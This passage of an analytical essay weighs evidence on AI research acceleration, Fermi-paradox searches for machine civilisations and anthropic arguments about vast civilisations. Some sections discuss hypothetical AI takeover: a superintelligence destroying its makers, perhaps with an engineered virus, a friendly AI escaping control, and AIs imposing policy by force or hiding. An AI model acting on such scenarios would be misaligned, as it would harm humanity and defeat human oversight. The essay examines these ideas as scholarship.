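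The central measurement was an index that combines many benchmarks. On it, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The estimate is good evidence of a speedup, but much weaker evidence of its size.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help its competitors.

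Anthropic's statements also varied with the audience. In a public report in August, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

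OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) tracked how much the company's staff used coding agents, how researchers spent their time, how many experiments they ran and how the company's models scored on a capability index. OpenAI described the agents' performance as uneven.

One weak spot seems to be inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best result achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. These results are early and come from a test of a single technique. If they hold more widely, AI is speeding up other parts of research much more than the search for new ideas.

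No self-improving process has run away so far, but that may change. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### What a speed-up would count for now

An explosion has had little time to happen. When Chollet wrote his essay in 2017, no AI could do a meaningful share of AI research, so we can learn almost nothing from the years before then about what happens when one can. Even at Anthropic, the period of faster progress that METR measured lasted about a year.

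A year is too short to determine p. In the growth model, each doubling takes less time than the one before in an explosion and more time in a slowdown, so a single doubling can't distinguish the two. The evidence would come fairly soon after that. If the first doubling took a year and p were 1.5, the next two would take 14.5 months together. If p were 0.5, the second doubling alone would take 17 months.

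For the same reason, progress at twice the old rate is evidence that AI is contributing, but not that its contributions compound. Ord's middle outcome, a one-time increase in speed, would look the same so far. The widespread use of AI in laboratories is even less decisive. Toner, Beers and colleagues' expert workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, describes some observers who take it as a sign that full automation is coming and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Both groups would expect researchers to be using AI heavily by now, but they should differ on whether the speed-up will keep growing, from twice the old rate to three times and then five.

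People who expect an explosion now have their own argument from absence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from METR's work that no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns had been observed that would stop progress from accelerating further. He wrote that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This argument deserves the same scrutiny as Chollet's. A bottleneck may appear only after AI has taken over all the other work, so not seeing one in the first year of acceleration is weak evidence that none exists.

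Google's October finding is decent evidence that AI had not doubled the pace of research there, but it barely counts against a modest speed-up, or against a much larger one later. METR's confidence interval at Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so an index of similar precision could easily miss a speed-up of 1.2. If AI takes over most of the work that people still do in these laboratories, and progress then continues at only about twice its old rate, the absence of an explosion will be far better evidence than anything Chollet could cite.

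## No machine civilisation is visible in the sky

Some doubters conclude that superintelligence is impossible because we see no sign of it in the sky. The Milky Way has a few hundred billion stars and is more than ten billion years old, so they argue that if superintelligence were possible, another civilisation should have built it long before humans existed. It would then have spread from star to star and rebuilt what it found, since almost any large project needs energy and matter.

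The reasoning began with biological aliens. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" In 1975 Michael Hart argued that if civilisations able to travel between the stars were common and old, they should have reached Earth. In 1980 Frank Tipler extended the argument to machines, reasoning that a probe that built copies of itself at each star it visited could explore the whole Galaxy for little more than the cost of the first probe. Since we see no such probes, he concluded that no other intelligent beings exist. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) call the apparent lifelessness of the universe the Fermi observation, and reserve "paradox" for its conflict with the expectation that civilisations are common.

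A machine civilisation would have had plenty of time to spread across the Galaxy. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would cross the Galaxy in about ten million years, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. Accelerating it to that speed would take about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what a large power station produces in half a day.

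Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it rare for dead matter to lead to a civilisation that spreads through space. The doubter claims that the impossibility of superintelligence is a large part of this filter.

### What astronomers have searched

Any machine that uses energy gives off heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that a civilisation that surrounded its star with a swarm of energy collectors, now called a Dyson sphere, would turn visible starlight into infrared radiation. A Dyson sphere at room temperature would glow most strongly at a wavelength of about ten micrometres, where ordinary stars are faint. Astronomers could therefore detect it even if its builders sent no messages and did not want to be found.

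In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues reported that none of about 100,000 galaxies observed by WISE, an infrared satellite, had a civilisation using more than 85% of the galaxy's starlight. The limit is that high because natural dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared. In 2016 Brian Lacki looked for galaxies hidden entirely behind screens only slightly warmer than the background radiation of space, and found none among about three million.

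Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, set much lower limits for 129 nearby galaxies. They modelled each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole using its brightness in 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the infrared. A swarm would dim the starlight and brighten the infrared by matching amounts, a pattern that dust and black holes do not easily produce across all 24 bands. To test this method, they added artificial swarms to the data. In galaxies with little star formation, they could detect swarms that captured as little as 4% to 5% of the light. They could explain the light from every real galaxy without a swarm. If the method never missed a swarm, the limit of 3 divided by the number of trials would be 3/129, or 2.3% of galaxies. Allowing for misses, Curtis and colleagues conclude that fewer than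 2.6% of galaxies have swarms that capture a quarter of the starlight.

*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) covers about 20,000 galaxies and sets limits on waste heat from technology at 1.7% to 2.9% of a typical galaxy's starlight. Curtis and colleagues object that the survey excluded every galaxy with suspicious infrared colours, which could have removed a real civilisation along with the dusty galaxies.

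Searches of individual stars have covered a far smaller share of the possible targets. Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala in Sweden, examined about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years, or about one in every 60,000 stars in the Galaxy. In 2024 it identified seven small red stars with more infrared light than expected. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, a 2024 follow-up, reported radio sources close to three of them, suggesting that distant galaxies lie behind those stars.

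In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) then observed two of the other four with the James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases the extra light came from a background galaxy about one arcsecond from the star, too close for WISE to separate them. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), which relied on older images, had found no background source near one of the two. Background galaxies therefore probably explain the remaining candidates too, including those where no galaxy has yet been seen.

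The surveys are good evidence against civilisations that use most of a galaxy's light, but much weaker evidence against smaller ones. A civilisation using a thousandth of the Milky Way's starlight would have more than 10²⁰ times as much power as humanity uses, and these surveys could easily miss one like it in another galaxy.

### Five steps and one silence

Seeing no machine civilisations would show that superintelligence is impossible only if everything else needed for a visible one were fairly likely. Life has to arise on a planet and produce a technological species. That species has to build a superintelligence, which then has to expand and be visible from Earth. The expected number of visible machine civilisations is the number of suitable planets multiplied by the probabilities of all five steps.

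Suppose the Galaxy has ten billion suitable planets and each of the five steps has a probability of one in ten. We should then expect to see 100,000 machine civilisations. If we lower any one of the five probabilities to one in 100 million, the expected number falls to 0.01 and the chance of seeing none rises to 99%. The silence therefore limits only the product of the five probabilities. If we reject hypotheses that give the silence less than a 5% chance, that product must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

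The surer we were about the other steps, the more the silence should count against superintelligence. Suppose there is an even chance that life is too rare for us to have neighbours, an independent even chance that superintelligence is impossible, and no doubt about the rest. This gives four equally likely combinations. The silence rules out only the one in which life is common and superintelligence is possible. Superintelligence is possible in one of the remaining three, so the probability that it is possible falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

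The probability that superintelligence is possible falls less if more past steps might have been prohibitively hard. If the origin of life, of complex cells and of intelligence each had an even chance of being that hard, we would be alone in seven of the eight combinations. The probability would fall only to 7/15, or about 0.47.

Both calculations assume that nobody can spread through space without superintelligence, but the travellers in Hart's argument did not have it. If ordinary civilisations can fill a galaxy, their absence needs another explanation, which would probably also account for the absence of machine civilisations.

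### Ranges instead of single guesses

The usual way to estimate the number of civilisations is an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy at one time. R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

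People who estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy usually use a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues show with a toy example how badly this can mislead. They multiply nine unknown factors to get the chance that a star has a civilisation, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars we would then expect 100 civilisations, and the probability of finding none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, about 21% of galaxies are empty, because several factors sometimes come out low together and make the product tiny.

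The real uncertainty is much wider, especially about how life begins. Nobody knows how complicated the first self-copying chemistry had to be, and the chance of it forming falls exponentially with its size. Sandberg and colleagues give the rate at which life arises a generous median of one origin per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. The average number of civilisations per galaxy is then 27 million, but the median is only 0.32, because a minority of scenarios with very many civilisations raises the average.

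They then asked how different kinds of silence should change the probability that we are alone.

| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at any of 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide engineering in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
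| Nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Hearing no signals from nearby stars is very weak evidence against machine civilisations, but the absence of settlers is strong evidence, because a single civilisation could have sent some at any time in the past few billion years.

Nearly all of this change is in the estimated probability that life originates. Its median drops by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the evidence, while the median lifetime of a civilisation drops by a factor of about two at most. The silence lowers the estimated product of the factors, and the factor we know least about can fall the most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct or that interstellar travel is impossible.

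That conclusion may not fully answer someone who doubts superintelligence. The model assumes that at least one in a hundred intelligent species becomes detectable, and Sandberg and colleagues admit that the result could change if that fraction were radically uncertain. Someone who thinks superintelligence may be impossible is radically uncertain about a late step towards becoming detectable.

The effect can be calculated from their row on galaxy-wide engineering, where they assumed an even chance that such engineering is impossible. If we are alone in the observable universe, we are certain to find no engineered galaxies. By Bayes' theorem, since finding none raised the probability that we are alone from 38% to 54%, the probability of finding none was 0.38/0.54, or about 0.70. That probability is 1 if the engineering is impossible, so it must be about 0.41 if the engineering is possible,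 because the two average 0.70. The survey therefore lowers the probability that galaxy-wide engineering is possible from 0.50 to about 0.29.

This is a real reduction, but superintelligence could be possible without leading to rebuilt galaxies. If there is an even chance that it would, and nobody could rebuild a galaxy without it, then seeing no rebuilt galaxies lowers the probability that superintelligence is possible from 0.50 to about 0.41.

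These figures depend on the enormous range for the origin of life. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020) uses a much narrower range, partly because nobody can test a theory in which life is so rare that it needs a universe far larger than the one we can see. Sandberg and colleagues accept that their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the past steps shrank below seven powers of ten. Bostrom has said he hopes Mars is lifeless, because if life had started independently on two planets around one star, it would probably be common, and later steps, including those involving AI, would have to explain much more of the silence.

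### If AI destroys its makers

Some people draw almost the opposite conclusion from the silence, that AI is possible and destroys the civilisations that build it. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) suggests that civilisations develop dangerous AI before they can settle a second planet, and so last only 100 to 200 years after they start using radio. With optimistic values for the other factors, the Drake equation becomes N = 0.01 × L, where L is that lifespan in years. That gives one or two civilisations in the Galaxy at a time, which today's radio searches would almost certainly miss.

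However, Garrett's own estimate that N is 0.01 × L implies that a new civilisation appears every 100 years, which makes 100 million in ten billion years. If one in a million had survived and spread, or left behind an AI that did, a hundred expanding civilisations would have started in our Galaxy alone. A danger that eliminates 99% of civilisations therefore does little to explain an empty sky. Sandberg and colleagues make this objection to every theory of universal self-destruction.

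The theory also has a problem if the AI outlives its makers. In one disaster Garrett describes, AI-controlled weapons start a nuclear war that destroys people and machines together. In the other, a superintelligence gets rid of its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus, and would presumably survive. Garrett grants that machines would be well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the Galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) points out that we should then be able to see what they do.

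Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the same answer at Davos in January 2026, when an audience member called the Fermi paradox the strongest argument for AI doom. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis replied that if AIs had wiped out other civilisations, "we should be seeing paper clips coming towards us". He was alluding to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paper clips. He guessed that the filter is behind us and was probably the evolution of multicellular life.

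De Visscher used simulations to estimate how many civilisations would be detectable if machines can outlast their makers. He treated building an AI as an additional hard step, but gave AIs a median lifetime of a million years, compared with 1,000 for biological civilisations. The two effects roughly cancelled, and the simulations gave medians of 0.68 detectable AIs and 0.46 detectable biological civilisations per galaxy. Replacing people with machines therefore does not make a civilisation harder to find, unless the machines soon die out or hide.

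The reply is an argument against AI being the Great Filter, but it offers little reassurance about AI takeover. A superintelligence that served its makers would also have reasons to expand, so an empty sky is about equally strong evidence against that kind and the kind that takes over. If the filter is the origin of life, nobody else has built a superintelligence, and we can't learn from the sky how building one usually turns out.

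Miller and Felton (2017), in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management*, draw a narrower conclusion, which Yampolskiy (2020) repeats in *On Controllability of AI*. Some attempts to protect a civilisation would leave visible traces if they failed, for example if an AI designed to be friendly escaped its makers' control. We see no such traces, so civilisations have probably not tried this and failed many times. That seems mildly encouraging for a civilisation considering the attempt. But Miller and Felton also raise the possibility that earlier civilisations held back because they had found evidence that friendly AI was too difficult or too dangerous, in which case the absence of traces would be a warning. If there were no earlier civilisations, the absence is no reason either to try or to hold back.

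In a later solo paper, *When two existential risks are better than one* (2018), Miller argued that the dangers from a filter still ahead of us and from hostile AI are anti-correlated, so evidence for either is some evidence against the other. If something stops nearly every civilisation before it becomes visible, it will probably stop us before we build an AI that spreads through space.

### Machines that keep quiet

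Superintelligence could also be common but hard to see. Ivliev reports that in 2026 the astronomer Sergey Popov suggested that civilisations will hand their largest decisions to AI. If prestige and romance are the main motives for settling the Galaxy, a rational AI might not settle it.

Ivliev disagrees, because spreading out also protects a civilisation from local disasters and lets it study other worlds. He expects small, slow probes that repair themselves and make a few copies, with no need for swarms around every star. Such machines would leave other galaxies looking natural, so the infrared surveys are no evidence against them. Ivliev still thinks their absence from our solar system shows that no old civilisation nearby ever reached this stage. That inference seems too strong, because nobody has searched the asteroid belt well enough to find a dormant object weighing ten kilograms.

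Other writers in 2026 proposed that AI suppresses expansion by force. They argue that biological civilisations are quarrelsome, so it would be surprising if every one of them chose to stay small, and any part of one that didn't could fill a galaxy. A dominant AI, however, could enforce a single policy across a whole civilisation for millions of years. On this view, the empty sky is evidence that superintelligence is possible and usually takes control.

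This explains how one civilisation might stay small, but not why independently built AIs with different makers and goals would all choose the same policy. If there are as many civilisations as Garrett's figures imply, nearly all of 100 million AIs would have to choose it. If there are only a few, their rarity would largely explain why we see none, and the theory would add little.

A physical version of the proposal is easier to test. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, so an AI that cared only about computing might work somewhere very cold, where its waste heat would be hard to notice. But a swarm that captures all of a star's light must radiate all of that energy away, whatever its temperature. To run ten times colder, it must be 100 times as far from the star and have 10,000 times the area. Lacki searched for the extreme case, a whole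 galaxy running at nearly the temperature of empty space. An AI could stay hidden by using much less energy, but it would then lose far more computing than it could gain from the cold.

### Civilisations we could not have seen coming

All of these arguments depend on the assumption that we would be here to look. If an expanding civilisation had reached Earth a billion years ago and put the planet to use, humans would probably never have evolved. Any species that evolves on its own planet and wonders why it sees no other civilisations will find that no other civilisation took that planet first.

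This affects Hart's and Tipler's argument most. A civilisation expanding at a tenth of the speed of light would fill the Milky Way in about a million years, so anyone could watch it coming only for a brief period. At almost any other time, it would either not have started expanding or have already arrived.

Distant galaxies are better evidence, for the same reason that white dwarfs were better evidence than the Earth about the danger of colliders. If a civilisation had rebuilt one of the 129 galaxies that Curtis and colleagues studied, and stayed there, we would still exist and could see the result.

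The problem returns if a civilisation travels between galaxies. Suppose it expands at a fraction β of the speed of light, c, from a starting point at distance D. We first see it after a time D/c and it arrives after D/(βc), so our warning time is the difference between the two. Now suppose such civilisations start at random times and places in a universe that isn't itself expanding. Those that started a time t ago have reached us if they started within a distance βct of us, and are visible but still on their way if they started between βct and ct away. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share still on their way, among all civilisations whose light could have reached us by now, is 1 − β³.

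The last column of the table shows the probability that an observer on an untouched planet sees no civilisations, assuming that an average of three have started close enough and early enough for their light to have arrived.

| Speed (β) | Warning from 100 million light-years away | Share still on their way | Probability of an empty sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 million years | 0.999 | 0.05 |
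| 0.5 | 100 million years | 0.875 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 11 million years | 0.271 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 1 million years | 0.030 | 0.91 |

If machine civilisations expand at up to about half the speed of light, the selection effect hardly matters, and an empty sky is strong evidence against there being three of them. An empty sky is almost no evidence against them if they expand at 99% of the speed of light.

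The column is right for someone who uses SSA and counts only observers on untouched planets. Under SIA, or by Thomas's reasoning about Jack and Jill, the fact that nobody has taken our planet also counts as evidence. Including that evidence returns the probability to 0.05 at every speed, as long as the hypotheses differ only in how often expanding civilisations start.

Hanson has built a model on this kind of reasoning. He divides aliens into quiet ones, which are hard to see, and "grabby" ones, which expand, change the look of whatever they occupy and prevent new civilisations from evolving there. On the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he argues that competition would push grabby civilisations to use all the matter they take, so we would notice any in view. In 2021 he and three colleagues assumed that such civilisations appear through a series of hard steps, like those in Carter's model of evolution,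 and all expand at the same speed. They estimated that grabby civilisations already occupy 40% to 50% of the universe's volume. In their model, we see none because they spread so fast that most places from which we could see them can no longer produce anyone like us.

If that is right, the sky would look empty to us even if machine civilisations had rebuilt nearly half the universe. But Hanson and his colleagues used the empty sky as an input, choosing a high expansion speed because we would see slower civilisations. Their model therefore shows that expanding civilisations are compatible with what we see, but it gives no independent reason to believe they exist. The model also depends on engines that can carry machines between galaxies at a large fraction of the speed of light. If the practical limit is closer to a tenth of light speed, the selection effect explains almost none of the sky's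 emptiness, and the best explanation is again that such civilisations are rare.

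## We do not find ourselves in a vast civilisation

Our own situation, as well as the sky, may give us evidence about vast civilisations. If civilisations with enormous populations were possible and not extremely rare, nearly everyone who ever lives would belong to one. But we belong to a small, young civilisation on a single planet. Some people therefore conclude that almost no civilisation ever grows vast.

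The physicist Ken Olum quantified this argument in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* (2004). He began with inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. Most versions of it imply that the universe is infinite, so everything physically possible happens somewhere, including civilisations that fill their galaxies. Some Sun-like stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so the oldest civilisations have had plenty of time to spread that far.

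A galaxy like ours has about 10¹¹ stars. If 1% of them have a suitable planet, and each planet holds as many people as Earth, about 10¹⁰, a civilisation that settled them all would have 10¹⁹ people. To be cautious, Olum assumed that 90% of existing civilisations are still small. Large ones would be about a tenth as common but a billion times as populous, so only one person in 100 million would live in a small one. He thought the real fraction was even lower, because a few civilisations might spread across ten million galaxies or use most of their stars' light.

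A simpler example gives a similar result. Suppose there are 1,000 civilisations of ten billion people each, and one of them grows a billion-fold. It then has 10¹⁹ people while the other 999 have about 10¹³ between them, so one person in a million lives in a small civilisation. In general, if a fraction f of civilisations grow by a factor R, the share of people who live in a small civilisation, or in the early days of a large one, is

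1 / [1 + f(R − 1)]

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) use this formula in *Universal Doomsday*. If R is a billion, the share reaches 5% only when f is as low as one in 50 million, and 50% only when f is one in a billion.

The argument does well on the first three questions. Citizens of a vast civilisation would live very differently from us, older stars have provided the opportunity for one to arise, and we would presumably know if we belonged to one, unless we were what Olum calls a "lost colony". The argument is weaker on the fourth question, about observers. The one-in-a-million figure is the probability of our situation only if we may reason as if we were chosen at random from everybody, which is the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

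### The doomsday argument

An older argument uses the same assumption to reach a conclusion about our future. According to *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Brandon Carter thought of it in the early 1980s but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie first published it in 1989.

About 60 billion people have been born so far. In an example from Neal, humanity will either die out after 100 billion people or settle the galaxy and reach 100 trillion, and the two futures seem equally likely. Under SSA, the chance of having any particular birth rank is one divided by the total number of people. Our rank is therefore 1,000 times as probable if the total is 100 billion as it is if the total is 100 trillion, so the probability of the long future falls from 1/2 to about 1/1,000.

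Olum compares civilisations that all exist, whereas Carter and Leslie compare two possible lengths of a single civilisation, only one of which will be real. Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, uses two examples to show that this difference changes the probabilities. In the first, a prison has one block with two cells and another with six, and a prisoner in a randomly assigned cell learns that its number is 2. Each block has one cell with that number, so the chance that he is in the small block is 1/2. In the second, one urn holds two numbered balls and another holds six. You pick an urn at random, draw a ball from it, and find that it is number 2. The chance that you picked the small urn is 3/4, because the chance of drawing that ball is 1/2 from the small urn and 1/6 from the large one.

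The doomsday argument treats humanity's future like the urn, but we are more like the prisoner if the universe contains many short-lived and many long-lived civilisations. A civilisation of either kind has the same number of people with early birth ranks, so we can't infer from our early rank which kind we are in. Our chance of a long future is then the fraction of civilisations that have one.

*Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, 2006) pointed out that our rank is still evidence about that fraction. Early ranks are more typical in a universe where most civilisations die young, so ours will probably die young too. The paper called this "universal doomsday".

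This version of the argument is often much milder than the original. If long-lived civilisations have a million times as many people as short-lived ones, and every value of f, the fraction of civilisations that are long-lived, is equally likely at the start, Gerig and colleagues calculate that our chance of a long future falls from 50% to about 7%. The original argument would reduce it to one in a million. But the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. They also considered an unknown number of dangers, each of which half of all civilisations survive. If large numbers of dangers are very improbable, our chance of a long future is about 2%. If the probability falls more gradually as the number rises, the chance is about four in a million, even though the two assumptions give nearly the same chance of survival before anyone considers birth ranks.

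### If vast civilisations really are that rare

One response is to accept that almost no civilisation grows vast, but it is difficult to explain why. Olum finds it hard to believe that war, accidents or a lack of ambition would stop all but one civilisation in a billion. He thinks the best explanation is probably a combination of obstacles. If only one civilisation in ten gets past each of nine obstacles, one in a billion gets past them all.

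*Too Early?*, a reply to Olum, looks instead at how the history of the universe affects when civilisations can arise. If they have become possible only recently, few have had time to grow. That would help explain why we are not in a vast one if we compare ourselves only with people alive now, but Olum points out that including future people makes our position even more unusual.

The argument also does not identify what stops civilisations from becoming vast. Superintelligence might be impossible, but civilisations might equally destroy themselves before they build it. An AI that killed its makers and had no experiences of its own would also keep the number of observers small. So even someone who fully accepts the argument has little reason to conclude that superintelligence or AI takeover is impossible.

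### Who counts

Another response excludes the inhabitants of vast civilisations from the reference class, the group of observers from which we imagine ourselves picked. They might be too different from us, or the inhabitants of each planet might have merged into a single mind. Olum replies that at least one civilisation in a billion would probably expand without changing its members in either way.

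Olum rejects the idea that the inhabitants of vast civilisations don't count because they settled this question long ago and no longer wonder about it. He compares this with the search for the Higgs boson, which nobody had found when he wrote. Physicists had ruled out low values for its mass because their accelerators would probably have produced it if it were that light. But civilisations that have found the particle no longer wonder about its mass either, so if we could compare ourselves only with civilisations still searching, we could have learned nothing from our own failed searches.

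We could also count civilisations instead of people. In the example with 1,000 civilisations, 999 are small, so living in a small one is unsurprising. Olum objects that if an experimenter assigned people to equal numbers of groups of ten and groups of 1,000, you should expect to be in a large group, even if each group discussed the matter together. Neal shows that counting communities can reverse the doomsday argument. Humanity now forms one intellectual community. If civilisation collapsed, humanity would split into many communities, while a civilisation able to settle the galaxy would probably stay in touch and remain one. Belonging to a single community would then be evidence that we will settle the galaxy.

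Neal points out that if the class includes any creature intelligent enough, our estimate of humanity's chances of reaching other stars could depend on research into whether apes can learn language.

*An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* starts from the problem that conscious animals far outnumber people, which makes us unusual observers. It deals with this by weighting each mind in proportion to how much conscious experience it has. If superintelligent AIs were built, they would probably be numerous and have enormous minds, so nearly all experience would be theirs. Since we are humans rather than such AIs, the paper concludes that they are probably rare.

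This requires machines to be conscious. The paper rejects the philosopher John Searle's argument that no digital computer could be conscious, but if Searle is right, machines could fill the galaxy without making us unusual. The weighting is also convenient, because nobody has a workable measure of how much experience a mind has, so nobody can check that people outweigh animals.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) makes the opposite assumption about machines. In its model, self-copying machines or something similar spread between galaxies, and the regions they fill stop producing observers like us. Observers like us then live only in unfilled regions, whether machines have filled 1% of the universe or 99.9%. Under SSA, our own position therefore gives almost no evidence about how much of the universe they have filled, and Olum's argument no longer applies.

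Brewer, Lewis and Goodman argue in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) that the reference-class problem is only apparent. Someone born in Wales has some evidence that the Welsh make up a large share of humanity, and enlarging the class from two countries to the whole world doesn't change this if she reasons about shares instead of totals. This works for shares, but not when the rival hypotheses fix the totals. In the earlier example of a coin that creates either 10 or 100 people, adding 1,000 people who exist either way to the reference class still means that being number 7 is almost no evidence of how the coin landed.

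### Letting existence count as evidence

The self-indication assumption (SIA) cancels both arguments exactly. In the doomsday example, SIA raises the odds of the long future by a factor of 1,000 because that future contains 1,000 times as many people you could have been. Your early birth rank then lowers the odds by the same factor. Olum defended this answer in an earlier paper, *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*.

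His later argument cancels in the same way. Suppose that on one theory no civilisation grows vast, while on another one in a thousand grows a billion-fold. The second theory predicts about a million times as many people, but the same number in young civilisations like ours. SIA therefore favours it by about a million to one, but this advantage disappears once we account for being in a young civilisation, which is about a million times less likely on that theory.

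Accepting SIA means accepting the presumptuous philosopher's bias towards populous worlds. SIA also has odd results in Kipping's model, which assumes that universes produce people like us in proportion to the number of expanding machines they produce. SIA then favours a universe that the machines have about 63% filled, since that leaves the most observers. A universe with fewer machines produces too few people, and one with more leaves them too little room.

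Neal's full non-indexical conditioning, which conditions on all your memories, produces the same cancellation without using a reference class. Your memories include your birth rank, so a theory must predict that someone with that rank exists, but the number of people born later makes no difference.

Brewer and colleagues object that Neal's method leads to conclusions that are too strong for the evidence. They imagine Alice, who has spent her life in a cell and knows nothing about life elsewhere. She doesn't know the chance that life begins on a suitable planet, so she considers each power of ten equally likely, down to some very small value. By Neal's method, her own existence should make her 99.9% sure that the chance is above one in a thousand.

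They would add a second step, in which someone picks Alice at random from all the observers who exist. This removes her confidence about life elsewhere but brings back the doomsday argument. Neal gives an example that makes that argument look foolish. The hundred inhabitants of the world's highest village don't know whether the world's population is a few million or a few billion. Doomsday reasoning would have them favour the smaller figure by about 1,000 to one because they live at the top. Brewer and colleagues reply to such cases that even a sound statistical method misleads the few people with unusual data. This is fair, but we can't tell whether our own position is unusual without knowing how many people will live later.

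Another limitation of Neal's method is that it works only if the universe is too small to contain anyone else with exactly your memories. He estimates that a duplicate would become likely only in a universe around 10 to the power of 30 billion times as large as the part we can see. Olum's universe is infinite, so someone with your memories exists whichever theory is true. The method then avoids Olum's conclusion only in a way that would also stop ordinary experiments from counting as evidence.

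### Known chances first

The doomsday argument looks stranger when the event that decides the future has not happened yet. Suppose the first ten people in the coin example live before the toss, and tails will lead to the birth of ninety more. Number 7 knows the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. Under SSA, she should still be 91% sure it will land heads. *The unpresumptuous philosopher* argues that people who reject SIA can end up with beliefs as extreme as those they criticise.

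Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, proposes that people who know who they are and when they live should match their beliefs to the known chances. In his example, humanity has an even chance of ending after 100 billion people or after 100 quadrillion, and you learn that you are the 70 billionth. SSA would favour the early end by a million to one. Thomas says you should still give each future a probability of 1/2. It follows that before learning your rank you should have favoured the long future by a million to one. He accepts this because nobody is ever so completely ignorant of their own place in the world, and we therefore have no reliable intuitions about what to believe in that state.

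This is the most convincing reply to the doomsday argument, because it explains why number 7 may trust a fair coin. It is less decisive against Olum, because nobody knows the chance that vast civilisations are possible, or whether it makes sense to assign a chance to that at all. Thomas suggests that when people call two theories equally plausible, they have usually taken their own place in the world into account, so that place is no further evidence. Someone who made the judgement without doing so could disagree.

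His view also has an unwelcome consequence in a very large universe. If the long future contained a million exact copies of everyone in the short one, you could not know which copy you were, and he concedes that you should then strongly favour the long future. His view also may not refute every similar argument. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) examines one that starts from how unlikely it seems that we are among the most important people who will ever live. Mogensen thinks this argument avoids the main flaw in the original, but he does not think we must accept its conclusion.

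### How much a disputed rule can prove

The table applies each approach to the two examples, starting from a probability of 1/2. The doomsday column assumes that humans are the only observers.

| Approach | 100 trillion people, not 100 billion | One civilisation in a thousand grows vast, not none |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting everyone | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| SSA, leaving out people in vast civilisations | 0.5 | 0.5 |
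| SIA | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thomas, if the starting odds are known chances | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brewer and colleagues, counting everyone | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

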